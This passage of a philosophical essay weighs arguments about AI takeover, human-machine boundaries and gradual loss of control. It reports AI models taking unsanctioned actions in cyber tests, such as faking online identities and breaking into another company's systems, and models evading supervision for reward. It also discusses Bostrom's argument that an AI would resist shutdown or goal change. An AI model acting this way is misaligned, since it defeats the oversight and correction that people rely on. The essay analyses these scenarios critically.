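| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Humanity and a superintelligent AI | Strange aims produced by training | Not fixed; the danger begins once anyone builds it | No |
| Burnham, 2026 | Governments, AI companies and AI systems | Not stated | Faster once AI improves itself | No |
| Company staff, 2026 | Researchers and their models; staff and executives | Rewards in training | Control already failing in some internal tests | No |

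Critics who mock the idea of robots with metal bodies and evil intentions are therefore attacking a view these experts do not hold. Most of the statements still put humans on one side and machines on the other, a division Rodney Brooks objected to. The 2026 reports blur it a little, because the employees who spoke to Mills fear that their own executives will put profit before safety.

### Ambition without malice

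Some critics object that experts have projected human ambition onto machines. People and their ancestors competed for food, mates and rank, and many people enjoy power. A computer program has no such history, so there seems to be no reason to expect it to want control.

Bareis and colleagues find some support for this in academic journals. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 records on AI and existential risk. Removing duplicates and papers on other subjects left 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of the three researchers. Anthropomorphic ideas of AI were common. Many papers treated humans and machines as competitors, an idea the researchers trace to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. One paper predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. But the review left out books,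 so it did not test the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom replies that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself. A program whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would calculate none after being switched off, so it has a reason to stay on, even though it does not fear death. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to acquire them, including ones that people are using. It also has a reason to stop its makers from changing its goal to forecasting the weather, because it would then calculate fewer digits. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to count sand grains, make paperclips or cure cancer.

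According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom compares this to filling out a tax return. Nobody has a natural drive to file one, but people with very different plans all do, because failing to would get in the way of those plans.

The thesis that intelligence and goals are independent answers the charge of projection well, because it does not depend on machines having pride, hatred or love of power. It also counts against the opposite projection, which is to assume that a clever machine will be decent. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid projection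 on their own side too, and reject the argument that overworked AIs will want revenge even though it supports their conclusion.

Still, an agent may have a reason to do something and not do it. Bostrom says agents would care about their survival "to some degree" and under a fairly wide range of conditions. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy. An agent might even change its goals deliberately, for example to convince others it will keep its promises.

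In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines how strong these reasons are. He uses decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to ask what a superintelligent agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires. He calls the agent Sia and supposes that its desires were picked at random. He finds that Sia would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. The second result supports part of Bostrom's list, but neither amounts to seizing the world's resources. Such biases are far from enough to establish Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

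Developers also do not choose goals at random. They train systems to be useful to people, and the outcome depends on how well the training works. Bostrom's argument is therefore best read as showing that a machine could be dangerous even without being malicious. Judging how likely that is requires evidence about how real systems behave.

### Advertising and distraction

Other critics focus on whom the scenario benefits more than on whether it is coherent. A company that warns its product might overthrow humanity is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes the industry's present course look inevitable. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, links the huge investment in AGI to inflated promises of a transformed civilisation.

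Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts politicians from the harm AI is already doing through biased decisions, false information and breaches of privacy. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru regards such talk as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI.

Swoboda and colleagues turned this complaint into a formal argument so that they could test its parts. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

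Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives signed the extinction statement, but so did many academics and others with nothing to sell, and executives in other industries have usually played down the dangers of their products. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several on present problems such as deepfakes. The researchers also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased.

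These are good reasons to doubt the argument, but they don't refute it. Swoboda and colleagues rely on examples, and some are weak. To show that companies take present harms seriously, they cite Google's chief executive, who called the output of a faulty image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company can do that and still prefer to discuss the distant future with legislators. ChatGPT could explain the rise in investment, but warnings could still have affected it. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter. Experiments that show people different warnings can test the claim about attention more directly.

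Burnham's programme gives some support to each side. His warning about loss of control came with £500 million for testing advanced models, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and with an inquiry into an attack on the welfare ministry. At least one present danger therefore gained attention. But Downing Street's account of the plan does not mention biased decisions or privacy, the harms the critics have in mind.

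Events in late 2026 also complicate the charge that these warnings are advertising. Mills reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his call to slow AI development when the company listed its shares, so investors heard the warning as they were deciding whether to buy. That could be good marketing. But the company has also delayed training a recent model to improve security, losing time against competitors, and the employees Mills spoke to were criticising their employers anonymously. A warning that helps sell shares could still be true. At most, the charge is a reason for outsiders not to accept a company's word about how dangerous its models are.

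### How much machines do on their own

The remaining objection is that machines do not act independently enough to take over anything. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, made an early version of this objection in a 2008 reply to Joy. He argued that Joy's case for pessimism fails where it concerns AI and robotics, and that we should fear what some people may do with robots rather than the robots themselves. He also thought that Joy and Moravec assumed a great deal in supposing that a person is a kind of software that could be moved into another body.

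Bringsjord added that after fifty years of work nobody had built a machine that could converse as well as a sharp toddler. He said his case against Joy did not depend on this claim, which is now out of date because chatbots talk far better than toddlers do. His advice to fear people has held up better, because governments and criminals can use AI to do harm without any machine rebelling.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a more general form of this advice. In what they call the argument from human frailty, AI threatens humanity only in combination with failings such as recklessness, greed and malice, so we can deal with the danger by dealing with the failings. They reply that several groups of researchers might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. A defender could call this failure to coordinate another human failing. But then every disaster involving technology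 is a human failing, and the advice no longer helps anyone decide what to do. To find out which failings matter most, people would have to study the disaster scenarios that the argument's defenders advise them to ignore.

Another version relies on an AI's need for electricity, chips and buildings, all of which people supply. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would therefore try to preserve humanity, and that people would have many chances to intervene before the economy could run without them. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could trade on financial markets, manipulate people and get resources without human help. This answer depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. A machine that is better than people at everything, including persuasion, could of course outwit them. The argument from physical needs is much stronger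 against a machine that is excellent at programming but mediocre at politics.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects the idea of an all-purpose machine. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. His objection matters to the takeover scenario because there was little evidence that machines acted autonomously. If AI systems only do what people set them to do, regulators should focus on those people and on particular uses of AI.

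When the article appeared in December 2025, Mueller's defenders could cite the AI Security Institute's first report on trends in advanced AI. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the institute had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and none of the models it tested had behaved harmfully or spontaneously.

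By August 2026 his opponents could cite the same institute. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. The article also reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is no longer reasonable to say that AI systems do only what people tell them to do.

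A defender of Mueller can still distinguish between a machine that chooses its own steps towards a goal someone gave it, one that resists attempts to stop or correct it, and one that adopts a lasting goal of its own. The cyber tests are good evidence that machines choose their own steps, including forbidden ones. The false reasoning that Mills's sources describe suggests that some models also evade supervision, at least when evasion earns a reward. Neither shows that a machine has a lasting plan to gain power.

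Bostrom's argument does not require a machine to invent its own goal, since a program told to calculate pi would have the same reasons to stay switched on as one that had decided to calculate it. Those reasons affect what a system does only if it pursues its goal persistently enough and for long enough. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, played as if it wanted to win, although it had no feelings about chess. It was no danger to anyone, because its goal ended with the game and it could only make chess moves. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by using tools and making their own intermediate choices, have far more ways to act.

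People could also lose control to machines that have no real autonomy. A House of Lords Library briefing for members of the British parliament cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In the passive kind, people stop overseeing AI systems properly. Mueller's objection does not apply to this possibility, because people can stop checking a machine's work even if the machine has no desires and never disobeys anyone.

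## Whether humans and machines are two separate sides

Rodney Brooks argued in a few paragraphs for Edge in 2000 that the division between humans and machines would soon stop making sense. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he added a more general argument that people are already machines.

### Brooks's argument

The Edge piece comes down to four claims:

1. A takeover needs an "us" to lose control and a "them" to gain it.
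2. People will build machines into their bodies.
3. No purely human side will then remain.
4. The merged people will stay a step ahead of pure robots.

Brooks concludes that nobody will have to worry about robots taking over.

He spent most of the piece on the claim about bodies. Besides cochlear implants, he mentioned trials of retina chips for some kinds of blindness, experiments in which nerve cells grow onto chips, and gene therapy. Laser eye surgery was so common that he worried he was missing out by wearing heavy glasses. At his laboratory, he had seen a researcher without lower legs step out of a lift on prototype robotic ones, with batteries and wiring hanging off them. He expected decades of moral argument and thought some cultures would accept the changes sooner than others, just as organ transplants were then routine in the United States but unacceptable in Japan.

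Brooks also predicted that schools would "fairly soon" have to stop children from switching on internet implants during the SAT, the US college admission test, and that the implants might later become almost compulsory for a new version of the test. More than twenty-five years later, children have no such implants, though schools have to keep phones and chatbots out of exams. So far people have connected themselves to computers much more through handheld tools than through surgery. In Discover's *The Robot Invasion Is Coming*, Brooks repeated that flesh and machines would integrate, this time through replacements for worn-out body parts.

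The fourth claim fits badly with the third. In the third, Brooks argues that the reporters' question has no answer because one of its parties will disappear. In the fourth, he writes that "we (the robot-people)" will be ahead of "them (the pure robots)", which assumes that there will still be two sides. He expects the robot-people to win this contest because they will have the machines' abilities as well as their own. That is a forecast, and it depends on whether people combined with machines outperform machines alone.

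*Flesh and Machines* contains a possible reason to believe the forecast. Brooks thought engineers were missing a mathematical idea about living things, comparable to the idea of computation, that would explain why robots and simulated creatures kept falling short of real animals. He called it "the juice", and did not mean a soul or new physics. If he was right, a person with implants already has something that a pure robot lacks. That advantage would be temporary if researchers found the juice and put it into machines, as Brooks hoped they would.

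Later in the book, Brooks describes the outcome differently. *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*, a set of notes on Stanford University's website, quotes page 236, where he says people will be "taking over from ourselves" by redesigning their bodies. This answers the fear of robots, but Brooks still accepts that somebody will take over.

Brooks also gave an answer that does not depend on people merging with machines. In Salon's *Flesh, robots and God*, an interviewer asked him about *Westworld*, a film in which a robot gunslinger starts killing people, and he rejected two ways a dangerous robot might come about. He said engineers will not suddenly build one clever enough to take over the world, because they build robots one after another, keep the features they like and add controls when a robot gets "uppity". He also said an evil genius will not build one alone, which he compared to building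 a 747 in a backyard. Both arguments rely on a division between an "us" that designs and a "them" that needs controls, and they hold only if designers notice bad behaviour in time and can remove it. In 2026 employees at the leading AI companies told reporters that they were having trouble doing so.

### People as machines

Brooks supports the argument with the premise that people are machines. A human body consists of parts that interact according to rules that come from physics and chemistry, and for Brooks that is enough to make a person, or a dog, a machine. He compares people to Genghis, a walking robot he described earlier in the book, and says they differ from it in complexity but not in kind.

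He then asks the reader to imagine a machine that copies a living person atom for atom. It would have emotions and would surely be conscious. A slightly changed copy would too, since every new baby differs from every earlier human and still grows up to think and feel. Brooks keeps making changes until he reaches something made of silicon and steel that works as a person does. He sees no point along the way at which the feelings would have to stop. He thinks people resist this idea because they want to be special, just as they resisted Copernicus and Darwin. Kurzweil (2002) replied in *Review of Flesh and Machines* that humans would still be special in one way, as the only species to face a challenge from an evolutionary process it had started.

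Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, now holds a similar view. He told Crockett, in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, that life is a computational state of matter that modifies itself and can grow, heal and reproduce. By that definition, a living thing differs from a computer in what it does rather than in what it is made of.

The essayist Steve Talbott objects that Brooks has not argued for his premise. In "Flesh and Machines: The Mere Assertions of Rodney Brooks", a chapter published by O'Reilly that takes its main title from Brooks's book, Talbott lists the sentences in which Brooks calls people machines, repeatedly within three pages. Brooks partly concedes the point when he writes that the dispute comes down to "core sets of unshakable beliefs". Still, the exact copy is an argument, and anyone who thinks living things are entirely physical will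 find it hard to say where it fails.

Calling a person a machine in Brooks's sense is not very informative, because an oak tree also consists of parts that obey physics and chemistry and so is a machine too. In ordinary speech, a machine is something that people make for a purpose and that somebody usually owns. The takeover scenario concerns machines in this ordinary sense, which does not include people.

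A shared nature also doesn't prevent conflict, since soldiers in opposing armies have the same biology. Brooks thinks it would be wrong to keep robots as slaves if they had feelings, which would give such robots a possible grievance. He therefore suggests keeping most robots as unfeeling as refrigerators. His premise of a shared nature makes a robot with its own interests easier to imagine, which supports the takeover scenario more than it weakens it.

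### What "no us" could mean

When Brooks says that there will be no "us", he could mean that no unmodified humans will remain, or that people and machines will no longer have conflicting interests. The danger disappears only if their interests stop conflicting, but all his evidence is about bodies.

Suppose a woman has a brain implant that helps her remember names. The manufacturer can change the implant's software remotely, charges her a monthly fee and collects data on the people she meets. If the company doubles the fee, it clearly gains at her expense, even though a surgeon might struggle to say where she ends and the device begins. Merging her body with the machine has not brought her interests any closer to the company's.

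*Flesh and Machines* illustrates the same point with Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Tom Ray wrote in the early 1990s. Short programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for processing time, and the copies contained random errors, so the programs evolved. Parasites soon appeared that were less than half the length of the original program. They could not copy themselves, so they used larger programs to do it. Other programs evolved that needed each other to reproduce. All of them shared the same memory and consisted of the same kind of code, but this did not determine whether they cooperated or exploited each other.

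Elon Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, follows a later version of Brooks's route. The New York Review of Books (2021) describes its long-term aim as merging everyone's brain with AI into a kind of hive mind, so that the "combined will" of the people of Earth controls the future. Musk wants the merger so that people stay in control, which means he assumes they could otherwise lose it. His plan also needs a way to combine the wills of people who disagree, and brain implants do not solve that old political problem.

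Merging with machines could even divide people into new sides. If a test practically requires an implant, children whose parents cannot afford one or refuse it will lose out. Brooks expected cultures to adopt the technology at different speeds, leaving modified and unmodified people to live alongside each other for decades. Andy Clark is far more enthusiastic about enhancement than Bill Joy was, but in a 2018 essay quoted in *Robots R Us* (Bownds, 2018), he asked what inequality people would accept while it spread.

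It therefore makes more sense to define sides by goals and control. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on whose goals AI systems should serve, warns that simple descriptions of an agent leave out its subgoals and competing goals. So a group can be one agent for some purposes and several for others. A company, for example, acts as one party when it sues a competitor, but as two when its managers and staff negotiate over pay.

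Brooks was right that whether someone is made of flesh or metal is a poor guide to who opposes whom. But a takeover is possible even if pure robots never oppose pure humans. A company of heavily modified people with very capable machines could take control from everybody else.

### Minds that reach outside the head

Clark questions the boundary differently in his work on cognitive extension, which does not depend on anyone changing their body. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), he and the philosopher David Chalmers ask where a person's mind stops. Their main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. Inga, who has a normal memory, hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes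 too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. So if Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, Otto believed it before he looked it up, and part of his belief was in the notebook.

They count a tool as part of its user's mind only if it meets certain conditions. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can easily find things in it, and trusts what he finds without further checking. The information is also there because he accepted it earlier, though they are less sure that this is necessary. In a 2021 interview for Dropbox's *The Mind at Work*, Clark says more briefly that information outside the brain is no different for the brain from information inside it, provided that access is fluent and the information is reliable.

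Clark's view has become more radical in one respect. He says that examples such as the notebook encourage the mistaken idea that a mind begins inside the head and then adds technology. He now thinks brains are, from the start, organs for building larger systems out of bodies, tools and other people. These systems overlap, and nobody owns all the parts. Yet he expects personal AIs to "fall just short" of belonging to his mind, even though he would be lost without one. He finds this mixing of people and technology more plausible and less worrying than a hostile superintelligence, and in 2021 he expected a lot of it before very powerful autonomous AI arrived. By 2026 the two were developing together, as people relied on AI for everyday thinking and companies ran AI agents that worked through long tasks by themselves.

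A chatbot differs from Otto's notebook in ways that matter for control. The notebook contains only what Otto wrote, and it stays as he left it. A chatbot produces answers its user has never seen, and the company that runs it can change how it answers. If someone consults it constantly and trusts its answers without checking, it nearly meets the conditions that make the notebook part of Otto. But those conditions also make her easy to mislead. A tool can do much of a person's thinking while serving someone else's purposes, so cognitive extension does not guarantee that the person and the tool are on the same side.

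If information on a phone is part of a person's mind, as Clark's idea implies, there is a case for giving it the same legal protection as private thoughts. In his 2018 essay, Clark says that law and policy are struggling with this because people no longer know "where we as protected selves stop". By calling these selves "protected", he assumes that there is still somebody to protect them from.

### Systems that include their makers

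Someone who warns that "the AI" will escape human control usually means a program. In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), the philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio argue that this leaves out most of the AI system, which also includes the people who design, install and operate the program and the organisations they work for. They call looking only at the program "sociotechnical blindness".

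Johnson and Verdicchio think the word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. Engineers call a program autonomous when it can do a task without a person directing each step, whereas calling a person autonomous means that she can decide for herself how to live. A reader who confuses the two meanings may conclude that a machine that needs less supervision is developing a will of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio would ask instead who decided to reduce the supervision, and why.

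Johnson and Verdicchio's definition of an AI system, which includes the people who run it, is a good response to news stories in which AI dismisses workers or denies loans, since a manager chose to use the program and could have chosen otherwise. It is less useful against the fear of losing control, because people can be part of a system and still fail to control it. In 2026, AI models took unsanctioned actions during security tests. The people running the tests were part of the system under this definition, which made them responsible for what happened but did not give them control over it.

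*Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, an essay in the art journal e-flux, connects the fear of revolt to the way people use machines. It cites the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who thought that we fear robots because we only know how to treat machines as slaves. This fits the origin of "robot", which comes from a word for forced labour. The essay considers a robot revolt less likely than people handing a bureaucratic society over to automated systems that are nowhere near perfect or conscious. Sociotechnical blindness would then hide who handed over control.

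### Firms and states

People have long lived with powerful agents that are not human. The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that states and corporations are artificial agents that people built to do what individuals cannot. A state can borrow money today and repay it after everyone who signed the agreement has died. It can also go to war, though it has no mind of its own. Danny Hillis, who had told Joy that people would get used to the changes ahead, described states and corporations as hybrid intelligences in his 2019 essay *The First Machine Intelligences*. They are built out of people and information technology, he argued, and their goals can differ from those of the people inside them.

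Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give an older example in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. A Sumerian scribe who kept accounts for a grain store did not understand what they did for the economy as a whole. The system was more intelligent than he was, in the sense that it solved a problem he could not. They also point out that a corporation or state already has a legal identity and acts in ways that no individual member fully controls.

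If Runciman and Hillis are right, "humans against machines" misdescribes many present conflicts. When an insurance company uses software to reject a claim, the conflict is between the company and the customer. The company consists of people, rules and machines, and it had a reason to reject claims before it bought any software. Anyone who asks only whether the software has taken over will miss who benefits from it.

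Still, a company made mostly of people differs from one made mostly of programs. An employee can refuse an order, warn a journalist or go on strike, and her bosses have to take that into account. Evans and colleagues compare future groups of AI agents to a courtroom, which works because "judge" and "attorney" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. This comparison underrates what people bring to a role, because some judges resist pressure that the rules did not foresee. If programs filled the roles, the organisation might keep its name, owners and goals but lose the people who could have refused. So adding AI to states and corporations can change them, even though they are already artificial agents.

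### Many parties instead of two

Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues offer the most developed recent alternative to the two-sided picture. His book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) draws on the theory of major evolutionary transitions, in which separate living things combine into a new kind of whole, as single cells once combined into bodies. Harvard Gazette's *artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports his view that human intelligence took off when people formed societies, and that those societies were one such transition. Long Now's *On Interdependence* (2026), a notice for a talk he gave in October, summarises the lesson he draws for AI, which is that life does not usually thrive through dominance and that cooperation is as vital as competition.

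Evans and colleagues apply this to superintelligence. They think it is almost certainly wrong to expect one enormous mind that improves itself until it is godlike. Instead, they expect billions of people to work with an even larger number of AI agents in changing groups they call "centaurs". One person may direct many agents, or one AI may serve many people, and the same person may belong to several such groups in a day. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026), Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika extend the idea to artificial general intelligence, which they think may arrive as societies of agents instead of a single model.

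As part of their evidence, Evans and colleagues cite research on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models' reasoning often resembles a debate in which different voices question and correct one another, although nobody trained them to debate. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models solved hard problems more accurately. This is weak evidence against a takeover by a single agent, because a system that debates internally can still act as one agent.

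The evolutionary comparison is also less comforting than it sounds. When cells combined into bodies, most of them lost the ability to live and reproduce alone. The mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from free-living bacteria and can no longer survive outside a cell. Both partners benefited in that their descendants are everywhere, but most people would not want to be in the mitochondria's position. A transition that combines humans and AI might likewise succeed as a whole while leaving people with very little say.

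Evans and colleagues expect conflicts of interest to persist. They say that no intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, and that power must check power. They suggest that a labour department could use its own AI to look for discrimination in a company's hiring program, and that courts could use AI to test whether a government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. These proposals replace two sides with many opposing parties, each with both people and machines. This seems closer to how power works now, though it assumes that no single party becomes strong enough to ignore the rest. Evans and colleagues warn that preparing for one giant mind could lead to policies against a technology that may never exist. If such a mind is built, however, the checks they propose may be too weak.

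Their proposals also shift attention from the individual model to the rules around it. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) likewise argues that safety should be treated as a property of the institutions agents work in, as well as of single models. In *Agent networks*, the consultant Neely (2026) accepts that a person, a program or a mixed group might fill a role equally well, but insists that a named person must own the whole system. Otherwise, a group whose members keep changing could cause harm that nobody is accountable for. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors work for Google or with it, and such an arrangement would suit a company that builds the agents, so Neely's condition is worth insisting on.

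Other critics reject the opposition between humans and machines without expecting the two to merge. A short text from the Hoover Institution says that the public argument about AI misleads by setting machines against humans. It argues that people are still in charge, because the meaning of AI will depend on the uses they design for it. Brooks thought the two sides would disappear because people would change, whereas the Hoover text treats machines as things that people use, so that only people act.

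### Richardson's objection to partnership

Describing humans and machines as partners rather than opponents is also a mistake, according to the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, reports that Richardson calls talk of human-machine collaboration "synthetical anti-humanism" because it blurs the difference between persons and artefacts and so dehumanises people. Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, agrees. She adds that collaborators need a similar status, with each able to act on intentions and bear moral responsibility, which present AI systems cannot do. She wants people to regard AI as a tool, and holds that the agency we ascribe to machines belongs to those who design and control them.

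Brooks writes that we "overanthropomorphize humans", meaning that we give ourselves too much credit for not being machines. In the Salon interview he compares prejudice against robots to the refusal of nineteenth-century Britons and Americans to treat Africans as persons, though he grants that robots are different. The comparison assumes that a robot can be wronged. Africans were people, and their enslavers had every opportunity to see that, but Brooks has yet to show that a robot could be a person.

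As a general rule, though, requiring equal status is too strict. A shepherd and a sheepdog work together, and the dog makes quick decisions that the shepherd could not make for it. Nobody thinks that the dog is therefore the shepherd's moral equal or should pay for a lost sheep. One can call a person and an AI system a team in the same limited sense, as long as the word "partner" does not excuse the designer or employer when something goes wrong.

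Margaryan also defines an agent narrowly, as something that acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on itself. That definition suits questions of responsibility, but a person worried about being harmed needs the broader one, which counts even a heat-seeking missile as an agent. Calling AI a tool settles who should be in charge of it, but not whether they actually are in charge.

The word "partnership" can also hide an unequal arrangement. Margaryan cites the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined a "symbiosis" in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. But he admitted that people might stay in the process more to help the machines than to be helped by them. A worker may be called a program's partner even if she spends her day correcting its mistakes at its pace and does not set its goals.

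### Whether the merged being would still be us

Brooks's fourth claim is that "we" will stay ahead of the robots, which is good news only if the beings who stay ahead are us. Joy had doubted that they would be when he wrote about the dream of self-replacement. Some enthusiasts for machine intelligence seem not to mind that possibility. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* calls them "extinctionists" and quotes Hans Moravec, who resents his own bodily drives because they take so much effort to satisfy and never go away.

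Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind the methods used in today's AI, has also accepted the word "extinction". According to Arena's *Watched Over by Machines of Blundering Guess*, an interviewer asked him about a future in which people gradually become cyborgs with AI assistance. Hinton asked what was wrong with that. The interviewer said we would lose our sense of what it means to be human, which would amount to extinction. After a long pause, Hinton answered, "Yep."

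The philosopher Susan Schneider makes the objection more precise in *Artificial You* (2019). Many people who hope to merge with AI share Ray Kurzweil's belief that a person is a pattern of information and survives as long as the pattern does. But a radical upgrade might change the pattern so much that the original person no longer exists. And if one machine could hold a person's pattern, so could two, but two separate beings cannot both be that person. Schneider concludes that someone who tries to merge with AI may end her own life and leave something else in her place.

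Schneider's argument is strong against uploading but weak against the implants on which Brooks based his case. A deaf woman who receives a cochlear implant keeps her memories, friends and plans, and nobody seriously thinks she has died. Brooks told Salon that moving a mind into a machine might not be possible for three or four hundred years, if ever.

The difficult cases are in between. Brooks's imaginary copy becomes silicon and steel through changes so small that none seems to matter, and he concludes that the final machine could have feelings. The same series of changes could make a person very different from who she was, even if she had no reason to refuse any single operation. The sociologist Sherry Turkle sees a comparable drift in people who have had no surgery. In an essay that Bownds quotes alongside Clark's, she warns that people who settle for robot companions are on a "voyage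 to forgetting what it means to be human". She thinks this begins when we merely consider such companions, because we first have to change what we expect from each other.

One reply is that people always change. A woman of eighty has little in common with the child she was at five, and each generation finds its grandchildren strange, but we do not say that somebody has taken over. This seems right but incomplete. The difference between growing up and being replaced may depend on whether the later person can understand and accept how she came to be as she is, and whether someone else arranged the changes for their own purposes. If so, the identity objection returns to the question of control. For example, an implant that a company can reprogram is more troubling than one it cannot, even if both are made of the same parts.

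### A hospital that uses AI for triage

Suppose a hospital buys a triage program to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The program uses each patient's symptoms and records to assign a score from 1 (needs immediate treatment) to 5 (can wait). One evening it gives a 4 to a man with stomach pain. The nurse suspects a heart attack and would have given him a 2. She is allowed to overrule the program, but she has to type in a reason, and every month her manager receives a list of how often each nurse has overruled it.

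If we divide the parties by what they are made of, the program is on one side and all the people are on the other. The nurse is in control as long as she can and will overrule the score. With thirty people waiting and her name on the manager's list, she may stop overruling it, and then the program decides in practice. This division makes it easy to see a decision pass from a person to a machine. But it also puts the nurse, her manager and the patient on the same side, though only the patient could die because of a wrong score.

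Clark's work suggests treating the nurse and the program as one system. She thinks with the score much as Otto thinks with his notebook, and the result is one decision, with her in control. This may describe her work well on a routine evening, but it fails for the man with stomach pain. Otto's notebook is part of his mind only because he trusts it, and the nurse does not believe the man's score. This account also leaves out the company that sells the program. If the company updates the program overnight, part of the nurse's thinking has changed by the time she comes to work, and she may not know it.

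Johnson and Verdicchio would consider a larger group, made up of the program, the nurses, the managers and the engineers who maintain the software, and Runciman would probably agree. On this view, the hospital is a single agent that decides how long each patient waits. The managers have most of the control, because they bought the program and wrote the rule about overruling it. The software company has some, because it chose the records from which the program learned. The man with stomach pain is not part of the group. Neely's demand for a named owner makes most sense for a group like this, because otherwise the nurse can blame the score, the manager can blame the nurse, and the company can point out that a nurse was free to overrule the score.

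Suppose the hospital stops letting nurses overrule the program. The nurses have lost a decision to a machine if people and the program count as separate sides, but no control has shifted if the whole hospital counts as one side, since the same managers run it with the same goals. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who used only the second would never record a loss of human control, however many nurses the program replaced.

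## How control could pass to machines gradually

If a hospital stops letting nurses overrule its triage program, it can reverse that rule as long as it still employs nurses who can judge a patient without the program's score. After ten years, it may no longer employ any. Danny Hillis told Bill Joy that people would get used to gradual changes. Other writers have argued that people would lose control by getting used to them.

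### The passage that troubled Joy

A long quotation in Ray Kurzweil's book disturbed Joy more than anything else in it. The quotation was from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil named only on the next page. Kaczynski was a mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over seventeen years. One bomb gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. He began handing the book to friends and watching their reaction when they discovered who had written the passage.

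Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. He expects people to lose control gradually, without knowingly handing over power and without machines seizing it. People leave some decisions to machines because the machines decide better, and the good results lead them to leave more. Meanwhile society becomes more complex, until the decisions that keep it running are too hard for any human to make intelligently. The machines are then in effective control, and people depend on them so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide".

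Dependence alone doesn't support Kaczynski's conclusion. We can't switch off the electricity grid either, but nobody thinks the grid rules us, because engineers understand it and can replace one part while the rest keeps running. A company can't manage without accountants, but it can dismiss a bad one. His argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about complexity. People who can't follow a machine's decisions can't tell a good machine from a bad one, so being free to replace it helps them little. Kaczynski does not show that machines' decisions would become that hard to follow. People might divide a complex system into parts they can check, or use one program to check another, though they would then have to trust the checker.

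He also considers a future in which people keep control of the machines. He thinks a tiny elite would hold that control and would no longer need anyone else's work. The elite might exterminate everyone else if it were ruthless, or keep them as something like domestic animals if it were kind.

### When taking decisions back stops paying

Kaczynski says little about the years in which people could still turn back. An example helps here, though the firm and all its figures are invented.

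A mail-order firm lets a program make a tenth of its decisions in the first year and another tenth every year after that. The program raises quarterly sales, the figure managers look at, but drives away loyal customers. Overall, it loses the firm £1 million a year for each tenth of the decisions it makes. Managers who discover this can give the decisions back to people, but they have to hire and train staff and rebuild the firm's systems. In the first year this costs £1 million for each tenth. The cost per tenth then rises by £1 million every year, because experienced employees leave and other departments arrange their work around the program. When managers consider taking decisions back, they count the gains over the next five years.

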